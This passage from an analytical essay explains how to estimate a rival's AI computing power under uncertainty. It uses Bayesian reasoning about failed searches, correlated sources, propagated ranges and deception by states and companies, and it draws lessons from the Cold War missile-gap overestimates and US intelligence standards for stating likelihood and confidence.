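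The searches find nothing. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.95, or 0.32, which reduces the odds from 0.25 to 0.079. The analyst should now put the probability of a hidden cluster at about 7%.

That result depends on the searches failing for different reasons. Teague and colleagues describe underground sites with off-grid power and construction disguised as mining, which could defeat both the satellite search and the search of electricity records. A state may be able to generate the power secretly, since *Mechanisms to Verify* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity. If the three searches tend to miss the same well-hidden sites, the chance that all of them fail could be 60% instead of 30%, and the probability of a hidden cluster would double to about 14%.

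| Chance that the searches miss an existing cluster | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a cluster after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 1% |
| 30% | 0.32 | 7% |
| 60% | 0.63 | 14% |
| 95% | 1 | 20% |

Searching the same images again would hardly change these figures. A source with different weaknesses, such as a worker who had installed servers in the mine, would help more. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest whistleblower programs for this reason. Baker and colleagues recommend combining images and public reports with inspections of suspect sites, although they expect inspectors to struggle at sites with strong operational security.

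The starting belief also matters. An analyst who began at 50% would still be at 24% after the same searches with a 30% miss rate. An assessment should state the starting belief so that readers who disagree with it can redo the calculation.

### Sources that share an error

Published estimates can also miss the same things because they share sources. The smuggling estimates rely on the same few journalists, and two of the Huawei estimates rely on SemiAnalysis data. If one news agency gets a chip count from an unnamed official and four other outlets repeat it, the count still has one source.

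If n estimates are equally uncertain, and r is the correlation between their errors on a logarithmic scale, averaging them changes the width of the interval on that scale by:

√((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

Suppose three estimates of a country's chips are each accurate to within a factor of 2. If their errors are independent, the average is accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is accurate only to within a factor of 1.9, so the second and third estimates add almost no accuracy.

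Nobody has measured these correlations for AI compute, but an analyst can at least trace each published figure to its inputs and give less weight to estimates that share them. Evidence about a single site is often easier to separate into independent sources. Epoch AI puts Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio at 691 megawatts. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch used gas turbine permits and images of cooling equipment to study the site. Meta may never install some of the permitted turbines, and Epoch's cooling model may give the wrong capacity for a unit, but there is little reason to expect both errors to occur together.

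### Carrying a range through a calculation

Estimating effective compute means multiplying several uncertain quantities, so the analyst has to carry the range through every step. The hypothetical example below starts with a site that has about 100 megawatts of IT power and assumes that the developer uses all of it for one 90-day training run. The ratio of chips to power is close to Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger. All ranges are 90% intervals.

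| Input | Central value | Uncertainty of input | Result so far | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 100 MW | Factor of 1.5 | 100 MW | 67 to 150 MW |
| H100e per megawatt | 500 | Factor of 2 | 50,000 H100e | 22,000 to 112,000 |
| Share of peak speed | One third | Factor of 1.5 | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.0 to 6.3 × 10^26 |
| Efficiency relative to a baseline | 2 | Factor of 3 | 5.1 × 10^26 effective FLOP | 1.2 to 21 × 10^26 |

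The interval grows from a factor of 1.5 either way to about 4.1. Most of the growth in the last step comes from efficiency, for which published estimates differ widely.

Multiplying all the low values together, and then all the high ones, would give a factor of 13.5 either way. That range would be much too wide if the errors were independent, but they are partly correlated. If the site has Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's, it probably has fewer H100e per megawatt and also reaches a lower share of peak speed in training. If those two errors always moved together, the final factor would be about 5.

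The table doesn't include the probability that the site is for inference, in which case there is no training run to estimate. The analyst should state that probability separately, since widening the range to account for it would hide it.

### Deception

A rival can hide a site, or exaggerate or understate the strength of its program. When a rival may be hiding sites, a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence that nothing is there, as in the example of the mine. Companies may exaggerate to attract investors, and governments may do so for prestige. A developer that used smuggled chips has reason to understate its compute to avoid sanctions. The same company could do both, by overstating its use of Chinese chips and leaving out its Nvidia chips.

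A boast is weak evidence if a developer would make it whether or not it were true. Observations that are hard to fake deserve more weight, but many of them can still be faked in one direction, to make the program look either stronger or weaker than it is.

| Observation | Appearing stronger | Appearing weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Announced chip count or training cost | Cheap | Cheap |
| Job advertisement or leaked document | Cheap | Cheap |
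| Large site giving off heat | Expensive | Hard, unless the chips are spread over small sites |
| Downloadable model, tested on unpublished questions | Very hard | Easy, by releasing a weaker model |

Faking even a data center's heat costs far less than buying the chips that would produce it. At an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour, wasting 100 megawatts for a year would cost about $44 million, while filling the site with 50,000 H100s at $30,000 each would cost $1.5 billion. A company would have little reason to waste that much electricity, but a government that wanted to impress or mislead a rival could afford it.

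### The missile gap

American intelligence faced most of these problems between 1957 and 1961, when it greatly overestimated the number of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) that the Soviet Union had ready to fire. Critics of President Eisenhower called the supposed Soviet lead the "missile gap".

The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In December, the American intelligence agencies issued a special estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program*, which "arbitrarily defined" a substantial capability as 500 ICBMs. According to a 1968 review, released as the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), the agencies thought the Soviets could have that many between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The journalist Fred Kaplan, describing an estimate he dates to November 1957, gives the end of 1961 or 1962 instead.

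The number 500 had little evidence behind it. In a chapter reprinted in the CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Kaplan writes that Air Force intelligence had predicted 500 long-range Soviet bombers and simply transferred the number to missiles. The bomber estimate had assumed that the factory made planes in batches of ten. CIA economists found from the tail numbers that each batch had only five.

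The agencies also disagreed about the missiles. The table shows how many launchers they thought the Soviets would have in mid-1961. The last row gives their September estimates of the current number, except for the Air Force figure, which is for mid-1961.

| Estimate issued | Main estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 | 185 | Low end of the main estimate |
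| August 1960 | Between the other two | About 200 | About 50 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 | About 50 | Agreed with the main estimate |

The Soviets actually had four launchers in mid-1961. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* gives the agencies' forecasts for mid-1963, which were also far apart. The Army and Navy favored 200 launchers, the Director of Central Intelligence 400 and the Air Force 700, while the actual number was 91.

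The Air Force wanted more missiles and bombers, so a high estimate of the Soviet force suited it. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and benefited from a low estimate. According to Kaplan, this was one reason few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the low figures seriously, although those figures were the closest to the truth. An estimator's stake in the answer is a reason to check the estimate carefully, but the estimate may still be right.

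The agencies also disagreed about how to treat an absence of evidence. By April 1960 they had examined about 95 possible launch locations and confirmed only the known test range. The Soviets had also tested ICBMs more slowly than an expert panel had predicted. According to the CIA review, estimators decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment could not be taken to mean there was no deployment. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the available evidence was negative, and that dismissing it led to overestimates.

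Each side implicitly assumed a different chance that the searches would miss a large program. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and Eisenhower had stopped the flights for 16 months, so a few launchers could easily have gone unseen. But a CIA analyst calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers. A program of that size should have left some trace, so the Army was right to treat the lack of any as evidence against one.

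Soviet boasting made matters worse. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organized mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted the claim in a paper that June. Repetition then made the threat seem better supported than it was. RAND strategists got their figures only from the Air Force. They tested their conclusions against attacks with as few as 150 missiles, not knowing that other agencies expected only 50.

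### Why photographs settled the count

The first successful flight of the Corona reconnaissance satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reports that by September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half the area where ICBMs were most likely to be. Many suspected sites had turned out to contain no ICBMs.

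Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the United States and Britain, had reported that spring that Khrushchev was bluffing. His word alone wasn't enough, but the photographs supported it and couldn't have been wrong for the same reasons. The agencies still estimated 10 to 25 launchers, with the top of the range allowing for sites they hadn't found, and even ten was too high.

Analysts could establish the number of launchers from photographs because launch sites were large, fixed and slow to build. The sites also resembled the test ranges, so analysts knew what to look for. A launcher came with the fueling, guidance and maintenance equipment a missile needed, so the number of launchers was a good measure of how many missiles the Soviets could fire at once, which was close to what American leaders wanted to know.

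Even a perfect count of a rival's chips would not show what the chips are for, how efficiently developers use them or what unreleased models can do. Photographs also can't show which chips a building contains. Similarly, the 1961 photographs showed about 50 sites for medium-range missiles, but not which type of missile each would hold or whether every site was fully operational.

### Likelihood and confidence

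The same estimate shows why analysts should separate likelihood (how probable a judgment is) from confidence (how good the evidence and reasoning behind it are). The agencies put the number of medium-range launchers at 250 to 300, essentially the same as in June, but the photographs made them much surer of that range.

American intelligence agencies now have common rules for expressing likelihood and confidence. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, assigns a percentage range to each of seven terms for likelihood.

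| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Both results from the invented search, 7% and 14%, count as "very unlikely", even though one is twice the other. It is therefore better to give the number as well as the term when a calculation supports it.

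The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a phrase such as "high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is easy to misread. Analysts must also distinguish information from assumptions and judgments, consider other explanations and, where appropriate, name observations that would change their minds. According to a research brief from the National Intelligence University, the directive never defined the levels of confidence, so agencies use them inconsistently. An assessment should therefore explain why confidence is high, moderate or low.

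Confidence can also differ between parts of one assessment. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote that the evidence on how Soviet ICBMs performed was fairly firm, while the evidence on how many there were was "fragmentary and equivocal". For a rival's AI program, the evidence on quantity is usually firmer than the evidence on performance.

A short assessment of China that follows these rules might read:

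China's industry ministry reported AI computing capacity equal to about 2.2 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of June 2026. Adding estimates of rented chips to that figure suggests that Chinese organizations could likely use 2 to 4 million H100e in mid-2026. Confidence in this estimate is moderate because outsiders can't fully check the official count and estimates of rented compute vary widely. The estimate assumes that the ministry did not count chips abroad, and cloud providers' billing records could change it. In independent tests, leading Chinese models released in the first half of 2026 performed like American models from roughly three to eight months earlier. China's best unreleased models are likely also less capable than America's, but confidence in this judgment is low because it is inferred from released models. It assumes that Chinese laboratories do not hold back their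 best models for much longer than American ones. A Chinese model that beat the best restricted American models on unpublished questions would overturn this judgment.
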